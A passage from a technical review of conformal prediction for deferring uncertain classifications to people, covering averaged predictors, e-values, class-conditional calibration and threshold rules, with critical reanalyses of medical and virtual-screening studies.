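| Mean of ten predictors | 1.9% | 5.8% | 20.8% |

At ε = 0.20, error rates of 20.4% and 20.8% on 2,115 test images don't support Meister and colleagues' claim that averaged predictors were significantly conservative up to ε = 0.5. These rates are compatible with a true rate of exactly 20%, but not with a markedly lower one. The mean of five predictors was also less conservative than the single predictor at all three levels, although averaging should make predictors more conservative.

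The results for averaged predictors come from one run for each number of models, while the results for the network and the single predictor are averages over ten runs. A second table in the paper gives different error rates for the same task at ε = 0.10, 4.1% for five models and 4.4% for ten. The gap between 9.5% and 4.1% is far too large to be sampling noise in the test set, and the paper doesn't explain it. The digit task is therefore weak evidence about the shape of the curve.

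Almost all the errors on this task were empty sets. For the mean of five predictors at ε = 0.05, 4.49% of the sets were errors and 4.44% were empty, so only about 1 in 2,000 single-label predictions was wrong. Deferring the empty sets would have sent nearly all the errors to a person.

The harder tasks are more informative. At ε = 0.10, means of two, five and ten predictors all stayed below 10% errors on every one of the seven tasks, while the network exceeded 10% on six. For the five tasks that did not involve only two digits, the results were:

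| Task | Errors, network | Deferred, network | Errors, mean of five | Deferred, mean of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, ten classes | 11.4% | 51.4% | 4.3% | 31.0% |
| Postal digits, ten classes | 19.7% | 36.4% | 4.6% | 64.7% |
| Bank marketing | 19.4% | 16.4% | 8.1% | 3.7% |
| Red or white wine | 14.0% | 10.2% | 0% | 100% |
| Edible or poisonous mushrooms | 14.3% | 13.9% | 7.2% | 2.6% |

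On three of the five tasks, the averaged predictor made fewer errors and also deferred fewer cases, so the network gave up considerable performance for its speed. However, Meister and colleagues also used the new objective to train the models inside the averaged predictors, and ordinary training might have given different results.

### What excess conservatism costs

Linusson and colleagues describe the violation at small ε as uninteresting because errors are rarer than the nominal rate, but they also count the needlessly large prediction sets as a problem. Calling the violation uninteresting is fair for a hospital worried only about missed cancers, since a real error rate of 0.5% at a nominal 5% harms no patient by itself.

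The sets grow because one predictor with a high p-value for a wrong label can be enough to keep that label. The mean of K p-values can be at or below ε only if none of them exceeds Kε. With ten predictors and ε = 0.01, a single p-value of 0.11 for a wrong label keeps it in the set, even if the other nine are almost zero. At lower levels, an even smaller p-value is enough. On the wine data, averaging five predictors led to deferral in every case, but this may be an extreme example, since averaging two gave a single label to 83% of the wines.

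How conservatism affects deferral depends on whether ε is above or below the model's error rate. On the zeros and ones, the model was almost perfect, and errors at ε = 0.05 came from empty sets. The mean of ten predictors was more conservative there than the mean of five and deferred fewer cases, 1.9% against 4.4%. But catching a model's mistakes requires an ε below its error rate, where a more conservative predictor returns more double sets. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, a classifier that behaved at ε = 0.05 as a valid one does at 0.01 would send 250 more cases to people.

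Greater stability may justify some of this conservatism. In the drug data of Carlsson and colleagues, averaging widened the typical prediction range from support vector machines at ε = 0.2 by about a third on one dataset and by only 2% on the other. On the first dataset, the narrowest quarter of the ranges missed the true value 46% of the time for a single predictor and 21% for the averaged one. Users are most likely to act on narrow ranges, so averaging made the predictions they would use much more reliable here. The classification studies above don't report a similar comparison for single-label sets.

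A user might try to recover the lost efficiency by raising ε. With two independent predictors, a nominal level of about 0.158 gives a real error rate of 5%. But if the predictors agree completely, the error rate is 15.8%. Without labelled test cases, the user can't tell how far the real error rate is below the nominal level. This also makes estimates of the accepted error rate uncertain. For high-stakes deferral, I consider this uncertainty a larger drawback than the extra deferred cases.

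### Repairs

The simplest way to guarantee validity is to double the averaged p-value, or equivalently to run the predictor at ε/2. Vovk (2020) notes in *Cross-conformal e-prediction* that the guarantee needs this doubling when nothing is known about the dependence between the p-values. Doubling removes the risk of too many errors but worsens the usual problem of conservativeness. With two independent predictors, the error rate at a nominal 5% falls from 0.5% to 0.125%.

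Another option is to make the component models more alike. One way is to use forests with more than five trees, which are more stable. Vovk and colleagues suggest using the same random seed in every fold, or averaging each example's scores over several seeds before computing p-values. Both of their suggestions bring the curve closer to the diagonal. However, making the models more alike also reduces the benefit of averaging them, and models that agree completely gain nothing from it.

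#### Calibrating after combining

A third approach combines the models before calibrating. Gauraha and Spjuth (2021), in *Synergy Conformal Prediction*, train several models, average their scores for each example, and compute one p-value from a shared calibration set. The averaged score is itself a nonconformity score, so the ordinary rank argument applies and the predictor is valid. However, the models can't be trained on the calibration examples.

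Gauraha and Spjuth tested the method on ten datasets, dividing the training data into three parts and training one model on each. They measured efficiency by the sum of the p-values of wrong labels, where lower is better. Across two kinds of support vector machine, the combined predictor beat the best of the three separate ones in 11 of 20 comparisons, tied in two and lost in seven. A single predictor trained on all the data was usually much better than either. On the spam data with a linear model, for example, it scored 0.03, against 0.36 for the combined predictor. The method is therefore better suited to organisations that can't pool their data than to those that can.

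The combined p-value can also be calibrated itself. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) covers calibration examples with several sampled labels because experts disagree. Averaging the resulting p-values guarantees only that the error rate is at most 2ε, so the paper also offers a version that combines them through an empirical distribution function.

*Class conditional conformal prediction for multiple inputs by p-value aggregation* (2025) deals with several observations of one object. Its method turns the whole list of p-values into a new score and finds the cut-off by simulation, which clearly outperformed combining the separate prediction sets by vote. The simulation is possible because the joint distribution of p-values that share a calibration set is known. When different models are applied to a single case, the joint distribution of their p-values is unknown,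 so calibrating the combined p-values requires labelled examples instead.

#### Replacing p-values with e-values

The remaining repair replaces p-values with e-values. An e-value is never negative, and its expected value is at most 1 when the label being tested is true. A large e-value is evidence against the label. By Markov's inequality, the e-value of the true label reaches 1/ε with probability at most ε, so a classifier that drops every label whose e-value is at least 1/ε is conservatively valid.

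The mean of several e-values is always an e-value, whatever the dependence between them, because the expected value of a mean is the mean of the expected values. Averaging e-values therefore doesn't need the factor of two used when averaging p-values. Vovk used this in 2020 to define a cross-conformal method that is always valid.

A conformal e-value is the new case's nonconformity score divided by the average score of the calibration examples and the new case together. Suppose the score for a label with model probability q is the odds against it, (1 − q)/q, and the scores of 999 calibration examples add up to 300. A label with probability 0.01 has a score of 99 and an e-value of 99/0.399, or about 248, so the classifier drops it at ε = 0.01, where the threshold is 100. A label with probability 0.05 has a score of 19 and an e-value of about 60, so the classifier drops it at ε = 0.05 but keeps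 it at 0.01.

The choice of score matters more for e-values than for p-values. If the score is one minus the model's probability, it can't exceed 1, so when the calibration scores average 0.1, no e-value can exceed 10 and the classifier keeps every label at any ε below 0.10. Markov's inequality is also loose for most distributions, so the real error rate may be far below ε. With e-values, the proven error bound matches the promised one, but the classifier may still be too conservative.

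Vovk (2026), in *Aggregation in conformal e-classification*, studies how best to average conformal e-predictors. In cross-conformal e-prediction, the number of folds determines the size of the calibration sets. In simulations with 12,000 training examples, three folds worked best for ten classes and ten folds for 100 classes. A more flexible version splits the data at random many times, in any proportion the user chooses, and averages the resulting e-values. Another version also picks the proportion at random, for users who don't know which one to choose.

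Averaging made the results far more stable. When Vovk split one dataset 1,000 times, the e-values for the same rare label fell into two clusters, one above 800 and one below, so the result from a single split could be misleading.

The simulations used labels without inputs, drawn from a model whose form the predictor knew. They measured the average logarithm of the e-values of wrong labels, and Vovk cautions that part of the improvement may be an artefact of taking logarithms. It remains to be measured on real data how many cases an averaged e-value classifier would defer at ε = 0.01, where a wrong label must reach an e-value of 100 to be ruled out.

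## Benchmark tests with rare classes and costly errors

A predictor can be conservative over all cases and still invalid for the class that matters most. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tissue samples are malignant, and a classifier run at ε = 0.05 makes only 10 errors. Its overall error rate is 1%, far below ε, so its calibration plot looks safe. But if all 10 errors fall on malignant samples, the classifier has ruled out "malignant" for 20% of the cancers, four times the error rate the user accepted.

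A class that makes up a share π of all cases can have an error rate as high as ε/π, because all the errors the guarantee allows may fall in that class. At 5% prevalence, this ceiling is 100% for ε = 0.05, 20% for ε = 0.01 and 2% for ε = 0.001. To guarantee by lowering ε alone that at most 1% of cancers are missed at this prevalence, a user would have to set ε = 0.0005.

Errors tend to be concentrated in the rare class because models learn the common class better. Common-class scores cluster near zero and make up most of the calibration set, so the shared cut-off is low enough that many rare-class scores exceed it.

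### Calibrating each class separately

Class-conditional calibration uses the same p-value formula but calculates each label's p-value from only the calibration examples of that class. For example, the p-value for "malignant" uses only the malignant calibration examples.

For example, suppose there are 1,999 calibration samples, 99 of them malignant, and the model rates a new sample 10% likely to be malignant. The new sample's score for "malignant" is 0.90. Fifteen calibration samples, all malignant, have scores of at least 0.90. With overall calibration, the p-value is 16/2,000 = 0.008, so at ε = 0.01 the classifier drops "malignant" and labels the sample benign. With class-conditional calibration, the p-value is 16/100 = 0.16, so the classifier keeps both labels and defers.

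Vovk proves that, under exchangeability, class-conditional calibration keeps the error probability within each class at or below ε. At ε = 0.01, a user would expect to miss at most one in 100 cancers, however rare cancer is. On spam data at ε = 0.05, overall calibration gave average error rates of 3.64% for genuine email and 9.06% for spam. Class-conditional calibration brought them to 5.10% and 5.15%. Under overall calibration, the separate calibration plots for the two classes looked roughly valid except in the lower left corner, which shows the low significance levels that users choose.

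For the spam filter, this raised deferrals only from 1.36% to 1.48%. Vovk attributes the low deferral rates to the model's own error rate, which happened to be close to 5%. Deferrals can rise much more with harder rare classes or lower significance levels.

#### The price in calibration data

Each class needs its own minimum number of calibration examples, and Vovk advises against categories with fewer than about 100. Rare classes in medical datasets often provide fewer than that. In *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model* (Bhattacharyya, Pal and Chakraborti, 2025), the rarest of eight kinds of skin lesion accounts for 239 of 23,254 images. A calibration set of 1,488 images would contain about 15 images of that lesion, too few to exclude its label at ε = 0.05. According to *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic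 Inference with Many Classes* (2026), small classes also make the true error rate vary more between calibration sets.

The shortage of examples from rare classes is worse in problems with hundreds of classes. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) describes a choice between small prediction sets that cover some classes poorly and class-conditional sets that are very large. Grouping similar classes is of limited help, because a class too rare to place in a group still gets the cut-off shared by all classes.

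Two recent methods give weaker guarantees. *Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* (2026) limits the unweighted average of the class error rates, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. With two classes, this still caps each error rate at 2ε, but with 100 classes and ε = 0.01, the method could miss every case of one class. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) estimates cut-offs for classes that have no calibration data. It uses the other classes to learn how far the cut-off for a class with a given description tends to lie from the shared one. Its guarantee covers only the overall error rate, so the estimated cut-off for a rare disease is a reasonable guess, with no proven limit on the error rate for that disease.

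### A virtual-screening study

Virtual screening uses a model to choose which chemical compounds to test in a laboratory. In *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening*, Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov (2026) compared the two kinds of calibration on four public datasets at ε = 0.10. They trained random forests on half of each dataset, calibrated on a quarter, tested on the rest, and repeated this for ten random splits. The table adds the ceiling ε/π for comparison.

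| Dataset | Share of rarer class | Ceiling on its error rate | Error rate, overall calibration | Error rate, class-conditional | Average set size, overall → class-conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BACE (blocks an enzyme) | 46% | 22% | 10.6% | 10.7% | 1.23 → 1.23 |
| BBBP (fails to enter the brain) | 23% | 43% | 35.2% | 9.7% | 1.05 → 1.26 |
| Tox21 (triggers a stress response) | 16% | 62% | 61.1% | 10.6% | 1.12 → 1.49 |
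| ClinTox (toxic in clinical trials) | 8% | 100% | 95.8% | 5.4% | 0.99 → 1.75 |

On Tox21, the rare class's error rate came within a percentage point of its ceiling, so nearly all the errors fell on that class. The pattern on BBBP was similar with a graph neural network or a chemical language model in place of the random forest, and with a different nonconformity score. Poor calibration doesn't explain the pattern either, since the random forest's confidence differed from its accuracy by only about 4 percentage points on average.

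Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov explain the failure with an identity. If the overall error rate equals ε, then

rare-class error rate − ε = (common share / rare share) × (ε − common-class error rate).

On BBBP, the common class had an error rate of 1.9%, which is 8.1 points below ε, and there were 3.26 common compounds for each rare one. From these figures, the identity gives a rare-class error rate of 36.4%, and the measured rate was 35.2%. The paper describes this as a prediction from quantities known before training, but the common-class error rate comes from the same experiment, so only the ceiling is known in advance.

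The errors were on ordinary molecules. In one split of BBBP, the classifier gave a wrong single label to 9 of the 13 rare-class compounds built on a plain benzene ring, a structure common in both classes. A filter for unusual inputs would not have flagged these compounds.

With two classes, an average set size of 1.75 means that at least 75% of the sets contain both labels. Class-conditional calibration therefore deferred at least three-quarters of the ClinTox compounds, half of the Tox21 compounds and a quarter of the BBBP compounds. The paper calls the increase in set size modest and reports that overall acceptance on BBBP barely changed, but its own set sizes contradict this.

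#### What the utility function leaves out

To put a value on the decisions, Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov gave each correct label 1 point, charged 5 for each wrong one, and charged 0.5 for each compound sent to the laboratory:

U = N(correct) − 5 × N(wrong) − 0.5 × N(deferred).

They applied this to 1,000 decisions about rare-class BBBP compounds. The counts below follow from the rates they measured.

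| Rule | Correct | Wrong | Deferred | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 584 | 416 | 0 | −1,496 |
| Overall calibration | 491 | 349 | 160 | −1,337 |
| Class-conditional calibration | 773 | 97 | 130 | +220 |

The first row is based on the assumption that the overall predictor would be as accurate on all compounds as it was on the ones it accepted, which was 58.4%.

The researchers then varied the cost of a wrong label from 1 to 50 and the cost of a laboratory test from 0.2 to 2. Class-conditional calibration stayed ahead throughout, by 540 to 12,942 points. It would stay ahead at any positive costs, because among rare compounds it gave more correct labels, fewer wrong ones and fewer deferrals.

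The utility leaves out the common class. Both predictors make errors on about 10% of all compounds, so class-conditional calibration mainly moves errors from the rare class to the common one. Per 1,000 BBBP compounds, wrong labels on rare compounds fall from about 82 to 23, while wrong labels on common ones rise from about 15 to 80. Deferrals rise from 50 to about 260. Under the same point values, the total for all compounds drops from about +345 to −5. Class-conditional calibration scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong label on a rare compound is more than about 11 points, with the penalty for common compounds still at 5.

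In cancer screening, a missed case may well do far more than twice as much harm as a false alarm, so the case for class-conditional calibration is strong there. However, that case depends on weighting the two errors differently, and the published totals weight them equally. The study also does not test the lower significance levels. A quarter of the ClinTox data contains about 28 toxic compounds, so with this split a class-conditional predictor could not exclude "toxic" at any ε below about 3.4%.

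### A benchmark with review costs

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) sets the cost of a missed positive at 10 and of a false alarm at 1, and varies the cost of a human review. Its experiments use 15 public datasets, including credit default, card fraud, mammography and truck failures, in which the rare class makes up between 0.17% and 30% of cases. Each dataset was tested with seven kinds of model, three treatments of the probabilities and ten random seeds, for a total of 3,150 runs, all at ε = 0.10.

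Averaged over all runs, class-conditional calibration cut the rare-class error rate from 69.5% to 7.8% and tripled deferrals. In the table below, the first cost column gives the published average. This average must include almost no cost for reviewing deferred cases, because a rule that defers 71.9% of cases could not otherwise have an average cost of 0.021. The last column adds 0.5 for each deferred case.

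| Rule | Deferred | Mean cost, published | Mean cost with reviews at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-based threshold, no deferral | 0% | 0.340 | 0.34 |
| Overall calibration | 12.5% | 0.413 | 0.48 |
| Class-conditional calibration | 38.3% | 0.143 | 0.33 |
| Cost-controlled class-conditional version | 71.9% | 0.021 | 0.38 |

Deferring most cases looks excellent when reviews cost almost nothing, but at 0.5 per review its advantage over a simple threshold almost disappears. Singh and colleagues report a larger saving of 38.6% at that review cost, with a cost of 0.313 for the cost-controlled version and 0.510 for the threshold. However, the threshold never defers, so its cost should not depend on the cost of a review. Measured against the threshold's other reported cost, 0.340, the saving is only 8%.

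The review price at which deferral stops paying follows from the same quantities:

break-even review cost = (error cost without deferral − error cost with deferral) / share deferred.

For class-conditional calibration, the averages in the table give a break-even review cost of (0.340 − 0.143)/0.383, or about 0.51. If the threshold's cost is 0.510 instead of 0.340, the result is 0.96. Singh and colleagues report that the break-even cost rises from 0.82 to 4.35 as the cost of a missed positive rises from 5 to 50. The increase is certain, because catching a more costly error justifies a more costly review, but the exact values are hard to rely on because the threshold costs are inconsistent.

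Reviewers also make mistakes. If they err in 10% of cases, reviewing a true positive costs 0.5 + 0.10 × 10 = 1.5 on average, three times the cost of the review alone. Singh and colleagues find that deferral still saves money as long as reviewers err in fewer than 18% of cases. They assume a constant error rate but acknowledge that many deferred cases could tire reviewers and raise it.

The benchmark also tested whether correcting the model's probabilities first reduces deferral. Isotonic regression, one such correction, replaces the model's scores with a rising step function fitted to labelled data. The text says that it lowered deferral by 6.8 percentage points, but the results table shows a clear increase for every family of models:

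| Model family | Deferred, uncorrected | Deferred, isotonic |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 34.3% | 46.0% |
| Random forests and similar | 26.2% | 41.3% |
| Logistic regression | 30.6% | 46.5% |

The table is the more plausible of the two. A step function gives many cases the same score, and tied scores can only enlarge conformal sets. The rare-class error rate also fell to 5–6%, well under the permitted 10%, as expected if ties made the predictor more conservative.

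Like the screening study, the benchmark does not show what happens at lower significance levels. Its oil-spill dataset has about 50 spills. If a fifth of them were used for calibration, the classifier would have about ten calibration spills, one more than the minimum for ε = 0.10.

### The case for plain thresholds

A user who knows the costs of errors and deferrals may not need conformal prediction. Under Chow's rule, a wrong label costs 1 and a deferral costs c. Answering has an expected cost of one minus the top probability, so the classifier should defer whenever the top probability is below 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the classifier answers only above 0.8. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 then lead to the same decision, so the model only needs to place each case on the correct side of the threshold.

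The same reasoning works for unequal costs. The benchmark assigns a cost of 10 to a missed positive, 1 to a false alarm and 0.5 to a review. Clearing a case has a lower expected cost than reviewing it if its probability of being positive is below 0.05, and flagging it does if that probability is above 0.5. The classifier defers cases between these thresholds.

Chow's rule has two well-known weaknesses. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. The rule also needs an explicit penalty for deferral, and *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) notes that this penalty is hard to specify in some applications. In those cases, one can instead set a target error rate for accepted cases and accept as many as possible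 without exceeding it.

#### Two-class conformal deferral is a threshold rule

With two classes and a score of one minus the model's probability, conformal deferral is Chow's rule with a threshold of q or 1 − q, whichever is larger, as Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova point out. Here q is the single cut-off produced by overall calibration, and the classifier keeps every label whose probability is at least 1 − q. If q is 0.9, it keeps any label with a probability of 0.1 or more, so it gives a single label only when the top probability exceeds 0.9. If q is 0.3, a label needs a probability of at least 0.7, and the classifier returns an empty set when neither label reaches that.

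Class-conditional calibration produces two cut-offs and therefore two thresholds, like the rule with unequal costs. In both versions, the model's probability alone determines which cases go to a person. At the same deferral rate, overall conformal deferral and Chow's rule defer the same cases, apart from ties, so neither can be more accurate than the other. They differ in how the user arrives at the threshold.

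#### Thresholds and conformal sets on passport photographs

Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova compared the rules on synthetic passport photographs, each with one fault, checked against 14 criteria. They tuned the plain thresholds on the calibration set to defer about 10% of decisions and ran the conformal rules at ε = 0.10. The results are averages over five divisions of the data:

| Rule | Deferred | Acceptable, wrongly flagged | Faulty, wrongly passed | Faulty, flagged outright |
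|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule | 9.6% | 2.7% | 3.9% | 80.0% |
| Two tuned thresholds | 7.3% | 1.5% | 4.8% | 79.8% |
| Overall conformal | 7.4% | 3.5% | 4.9% | 80.8% |
| Class-conditional conformal | 10.4% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 87.8% |

Chow's rule passed as many faults as class-conditional calibration while deferring slightly less and wrongly flagging fewer acceptable photographs. The two tuned thresholds similarly did better than overall conformal prediction. Class-conditional calibration flagged more faults outright, whereas Chow's rule deferred more of them, but this difference matters little if both outcomes lead to a new photograph. Tuning failed in 27 of 70 cases because no pair of thresholds came close enough to the target deferral rate, so the researchers used fixed thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 instead.

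The conformal rule also gave less control over the workload. The class-conditional version deferred at least about 10% of cases at every ε, because empty sets became common when ε was high and two-label sets became common when it was low. A passport office that can handle a retake rate of only 5% could reach that rate by tuning a threshold, but not by changing ε.

Retakes were especially common at low significance levels. To keep the chance of any error across all 14 criteria below 10%, Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova ran each criterion at about ε = 0.007, which requires at least 139 faulty calibration examples per criterion. The criterion with the most faulty examples typically had 114, so class-conditional calibration sent every photograph for a retake. Overall calibration, which pools both classes, sent 96%.

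#### What the guarantee adds

The main argument for the conformal threshold is that the user chooses its miss rate in advance. A passport authority can require that a given check miss at most 5% of faults, set ε = 0.05 for the faulty class, and rely on that limit as long as the data are exchangeable. The tuned rules give no such limit, because their miss rate depends on the threshold the search selects.

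The measured error rates largely support this. For ε between 0.10 and 0.30, error rates under class-conditional calibration differed from the target by 0.3 to 1.1 percentage points, which is within the noise expected from five divisions. At lower levels, where the limit matters most, the average error rate was at or slightly below ε. Single calibrations were less reliable. For the criterion on which overall calibration did worst, class-conditional error rates averaged 11% over ten divisions but ranged from 2% to 23%.

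Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova conclude that class-conditional calibration is justified when an authority needs a documented, auditable miss rate, and that a tuned threshold is better when it only wants the best results within a retake budget. This distinction is fair for the rules they tested, but a plain threshold can also come with a guarantee. Vovk describes a spam filter that discards a message only if the class-conditional p-value of "email" is at most ε. With 999 genuine emails for calibration and ε = 0.01, the filter discards messages that look more like spam than the tenth most spam-like of those emails. This is an ordinary threshold, and the probability that it discards a genuine email is at most 1%.

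Other recent work puts guarantees directly on confidence thresholds. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) sets the threshold for a language model's answers so that the probability of a confident error stays below a chosen limit. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026) compares such a rule with conformal sets on requests to a virtual assistant. At ε = 0.10, the conformal sets contained 1.67 labels on average, while the threshold rule gave a single label for 94.0% of requests, with a guaranteed risk of 6.3%.

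A hospital could therefore tune its thresholds to its own error costs and then certify the miss rate on fresh labelled cases. This requires many labels when the disease is rare. To certify a 1% limit, the classifier must miss none of 299 malignant samples, and at 5% prevalence, finding that many means labelling about 6,000 samples.

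## Retrospective studies on medical data

Most medical studies of conformal classifiers are retrospective. Researchers run the classifier on stored cases with known diagnoses, and no patient's treatment depends on the output. Such studies can measure error and deferral rates on real patients. Olsson and colleagues made the clearest attempt at a very low significance level, reporting one error in 794 prostate biopsies at 99.9% confidence. However, their method probably guaranteed only about 99.7% confidence for cancers.

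### Prostate biopsies at ε = 0.001

The biopsies came from a screening trial of men aged 50 to 69 in Stockholm. Olsson and colleagues trained their model on 6,951 biopsies, calibrated it on 837 and tested it on 794, with different men in each set. Two groups of 30 neural networks analysed small patches of each digitised slide, one detecting malignant tissue and the other grading its growth pattern. Another model combined their outputs into a probability of cancer for the whole biopsy. Calibration was class-conditional, with separate cut-offs for "benign" and "cancer".

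The researchers also tested the classifier on 179 biopsies of rare tissue types that pathologists find hard to diagnose. Some were harmless tissue that resembles cancer, and others were unusual cancers.

| | Ordinary biopsies (794) | Atypical biopsies (179) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, model alone | 14 (2%) | 44 (25%) |
| Errors, conformal classifier | 1 (0.1%) | 3 (2%) |
| Deferred | 175 (22%) | 143 (80%) |
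| Accepted | 619 | 36 |
| Errors among accepted | 1 (0.16%) | 3 (8.3%) |

On ordinary tissue, the one error that was not deferred was a cancer labelled benign. The deferred cases presumably included the model's other 13 errors, so pathologists would review 13 or 14 biopsies for each error they could catch. The classifier deferred 28% of benign biopsies but only 14% of cancers, so a clinic with a lower proportion of cancers would have to review a larger share of its biopsies.

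#### Which formula produced the single labels

With 471 benign and 366 cancer cases for calibration, the smallest possible standard p-values are 1/472 for "benign" and 1/367 for "cancer". Both are too large to exclude a label at ε = 0.001, yet 619 biopsies received a single label.

Smoothing doesn't explain this well. A label that fits worse than every calibration example of its class would have a smoothed p-value of τ/472 for "benign" or τ/367 for "cancer", where τ is a random number between 0 and 1. The classifier would drop "benign" only if τ was at most 0.472, and "cancer" only if it was at most 0.367. With a new τ for each case, we would expect at most 47% of cancers and 37% of benign biopsies to get the correct single label. A single τ shared by all cases could have produced the actual figures of 86% and 72%, but only if it was below about 0.37.

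The most likely explanation is a p-value formula that leaves the new case out of the count. Olsson and colleagues describe the p-value as the proportion of observations with more extreme scores, which is zero when no observation has one. Gauraha and Spjuth give a formula of this kind for the inductive method in their R package. Their formula counts the calibration examples of a class that fit worse than the new case, adds a random fraction of any ties, and divides by the class size plus one.

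Ola Spjuth is an author of both papers, and Olsson and colleagues did their conformal analysis in R. This evidence is circumstantial, but the inference can be checked because the analysis code and demonstration data are public in *heolss/Conformal_analyses*.

If it is right, the classifier excluded a label whenever it fitted worse than every calibration example of its class. By the rank argument, the error probability is then 1/472 (0.21%) for benign biopsies and 1/367 (0.27%) for cancers, two to three times the stated level. The prediction sets would have been the same at 99.99% confidence.

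We can't distinguish these rates from 0.1% using the test results. We would expect about 1.9 errors in the test set from the formula without the new case, and about 0.8 if the true rate were 0.1%. The one observed error is consistent with both. The two-sided 95% confidence interval for one error in 794 independent cases is about 0.003% to 0.7%. For the cancers alone, with one error in 354 cases, the upper limit is about 1.6%. The real uncertainty is larger, because the 794 biopsies came from 123 men and samples from the same man tend to be similar.

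Moving 528 benign and 633 cancer biopsies from the training set to the calibration set would have given each class the 999 examples required for validity and left 5,790 biopsies for training.

#### Atypical tissue

Deferral worked well on the atypical biopsies in that about 41 of the 143 deferred cases (29%) would have been errors, compared with 13 of 175 (7%) on ordinary tissue. But the few labels the classifier still gave were unreliable, with three of 36 wrong.

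In two of these errors, the classifier labelled Cowper's glands, which are normal, as cancer. In the third, it labelled a cancer that looks like shrunken normal tissue as benign. It gave none of the 108 harmless lookalikes a correct single label, deferring 106 and calling two cancer.

No atypical biopsy received an empty set, although Olsson and colleagues interpret empty sets as a sign of unfamiliar tissue. The sets for all the deferred cases contained both labels, so a pathologist couldn't tell from them whether a biopsy was a borderline case of a familiar kind or a kind that was rare in the training data.

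#### Other scanners and laboratories

Olsson and colleagues isolated the effect of a new scanner by digitising 449 slides on two scanners and training the model on images from only one of them. The conformal classifier was valid on images from that scanner, but on images from the other, its calibration curve lay above the diagonal at every significance level. The slides were the same, so the scanner must have caused the difference.

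The classifier also failed the validity test on 330 slides from the Karolinska University Hospital and 1,220 from Stavanger in Norway. Those slides differed in scanner and laboratory, and different pathologists had graded the Stavanger slides, so the study can't separate the effects of these differences.

Olsson and colleagues then drew random samples of increasing size to see how many cases a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needed to detect each difference. It needed 49 for the new scanner, 10 for Karolinska and 12 for Stavanger. So few were enough because the differences were large. With 10 cases, the test detects only gaps of roughly 40 percentage points or more between two distributions, and with 49 cases, gaps of roughly 20 or more. A hospital that checked 50 slides this way would have almost no chance of noticing that its error rate had risen from 0.1% to 1%.

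### Choosing ε to maximise single labels

Multiple sclerosis usually begins with a relapsing stage, in which relapses are followed by recovery, and may later enter a progressive stage of steady decline. Doctors recognise the change about three years late on average, and most drugs for the relapsing stage do little in the progressive one. Parakkal Sreenivasan and colleagues trained a random forest on Swedish registry data to tell the two stages apart at each hospital visit. They calibrated it separately for each stage on 5,771 visits by 720 patients and tested it on 28,323 visits by 3,595 other patients.

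Besides ε = 0.07, the level with the most correct single labels, they report results at two lower levels:

| ε | Correct single labels | Wrong single labels | Deferred (both labels) | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 26,100 (92.1%) | 2,073 (7.3%) | 150 (0.5%) | 7.4% |
| 0.05 | 25,467 (89.9%) | 1,437 (5.1%) | 1,419 (5.0%) | 5.3% |
| 0.01 | 22,940 (81.0%) | 382 (1.3%) | 5,001 (17.7%) | 1.6% |

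Choosing the significance level ε that gives the most correct single-label predictions nearly eliminates deferral, because the number of these predictions peaks near the level where two-label sets have disappeared and empty sets begin to appear. For a model that was wrong 30% of the time, this rule would choose an ε of around 0.30.

Deferral removed errors much more efficiently at the lower significance levels. Lowering ε from 0.07 to 0.05 deferred 1,269 more visits and removed 636 wrong labels, so about half of the newly deferred visits would have been labeled wrongly. At ε = 0.01, deferring 18% of visits removed 82% of the wrong labels that remained at 0.07.

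For one patient, at ε = 0.07, the classifier labelled four consecutive visits progressive and then went back to relapsing, a reversal that doctors generally consider impossible. At ε = 0.05, it gave both labels to three of the visits around the change and made no errors for this patient.

#### Many visits by the same patients

At ε = 0.01, the error rate was 1.35% overall (382 errors) and 1.5% for visits in the relapsing stage. If the visits were independent, a true error rate of 1% would produce about 283 errors overall, with a standard deviation of 17, so 382 would be clear evidence that the true rate was above 1%. Parakkal Sreenivasan and colleagues call the classifier's validity excellent based on the full calibration plot, where a gap of a third of a percentage point is too small to see.

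But the visits are not independent. At most 158 of the 3,595 test patients accounted for 56% of the wrong labels. The researchers rightly kept each patient's visits together when they split the data, but the visits are still not fully exchangeable. A calibration visit usually has several others by the same patient in the calibration set, while a new patient's visit has none.

Repeated visits also reduce the effective size of the calibration set. In the extreme case where each patient's visits all had the same score, the 5,771 calibration visits would be equivalent to at most 720 independent cases. The standard deviation of the true error rate at ε = 0.01 would then be about 0.37 percentage points, and a rate of 1.35% would not be unusual. Calibrating on one randomly chosen visit per patient would restore exchangeability with a random visit by a new patient, but the calibration set would be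 smaller.

The guarantee also applies to the average over all visits rather than to each patient, so the model may give one patient the wrong label for years while the average error rate still looks acceptable.

#### Errors that may be early diagnoses

Some of the labels counted as errors may be correct. Among the 118 relapsing patients whom the classifier most often labelled progressive, 98 had a p-value for "progressive" that rose steadily over time. Parakkal Sreenivasan and colleagues suggest that the model may have detected the change before the doctors did. This is plausible, given the usual delay in diagnosis, but the registry can't confirm it because its diagnoses may be late.

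The classifier also detected some changes later than the registry did, as in 38 of the 40 progressive patients it most often labelled relapsing. Many of these patients were under 40 or only mildly disabled. The 7.3% is therefore strictly a rate of disagreement with the registry, and conformal prediction only guarantees a limit on that disagreement.

### Same ε, very different usefulness

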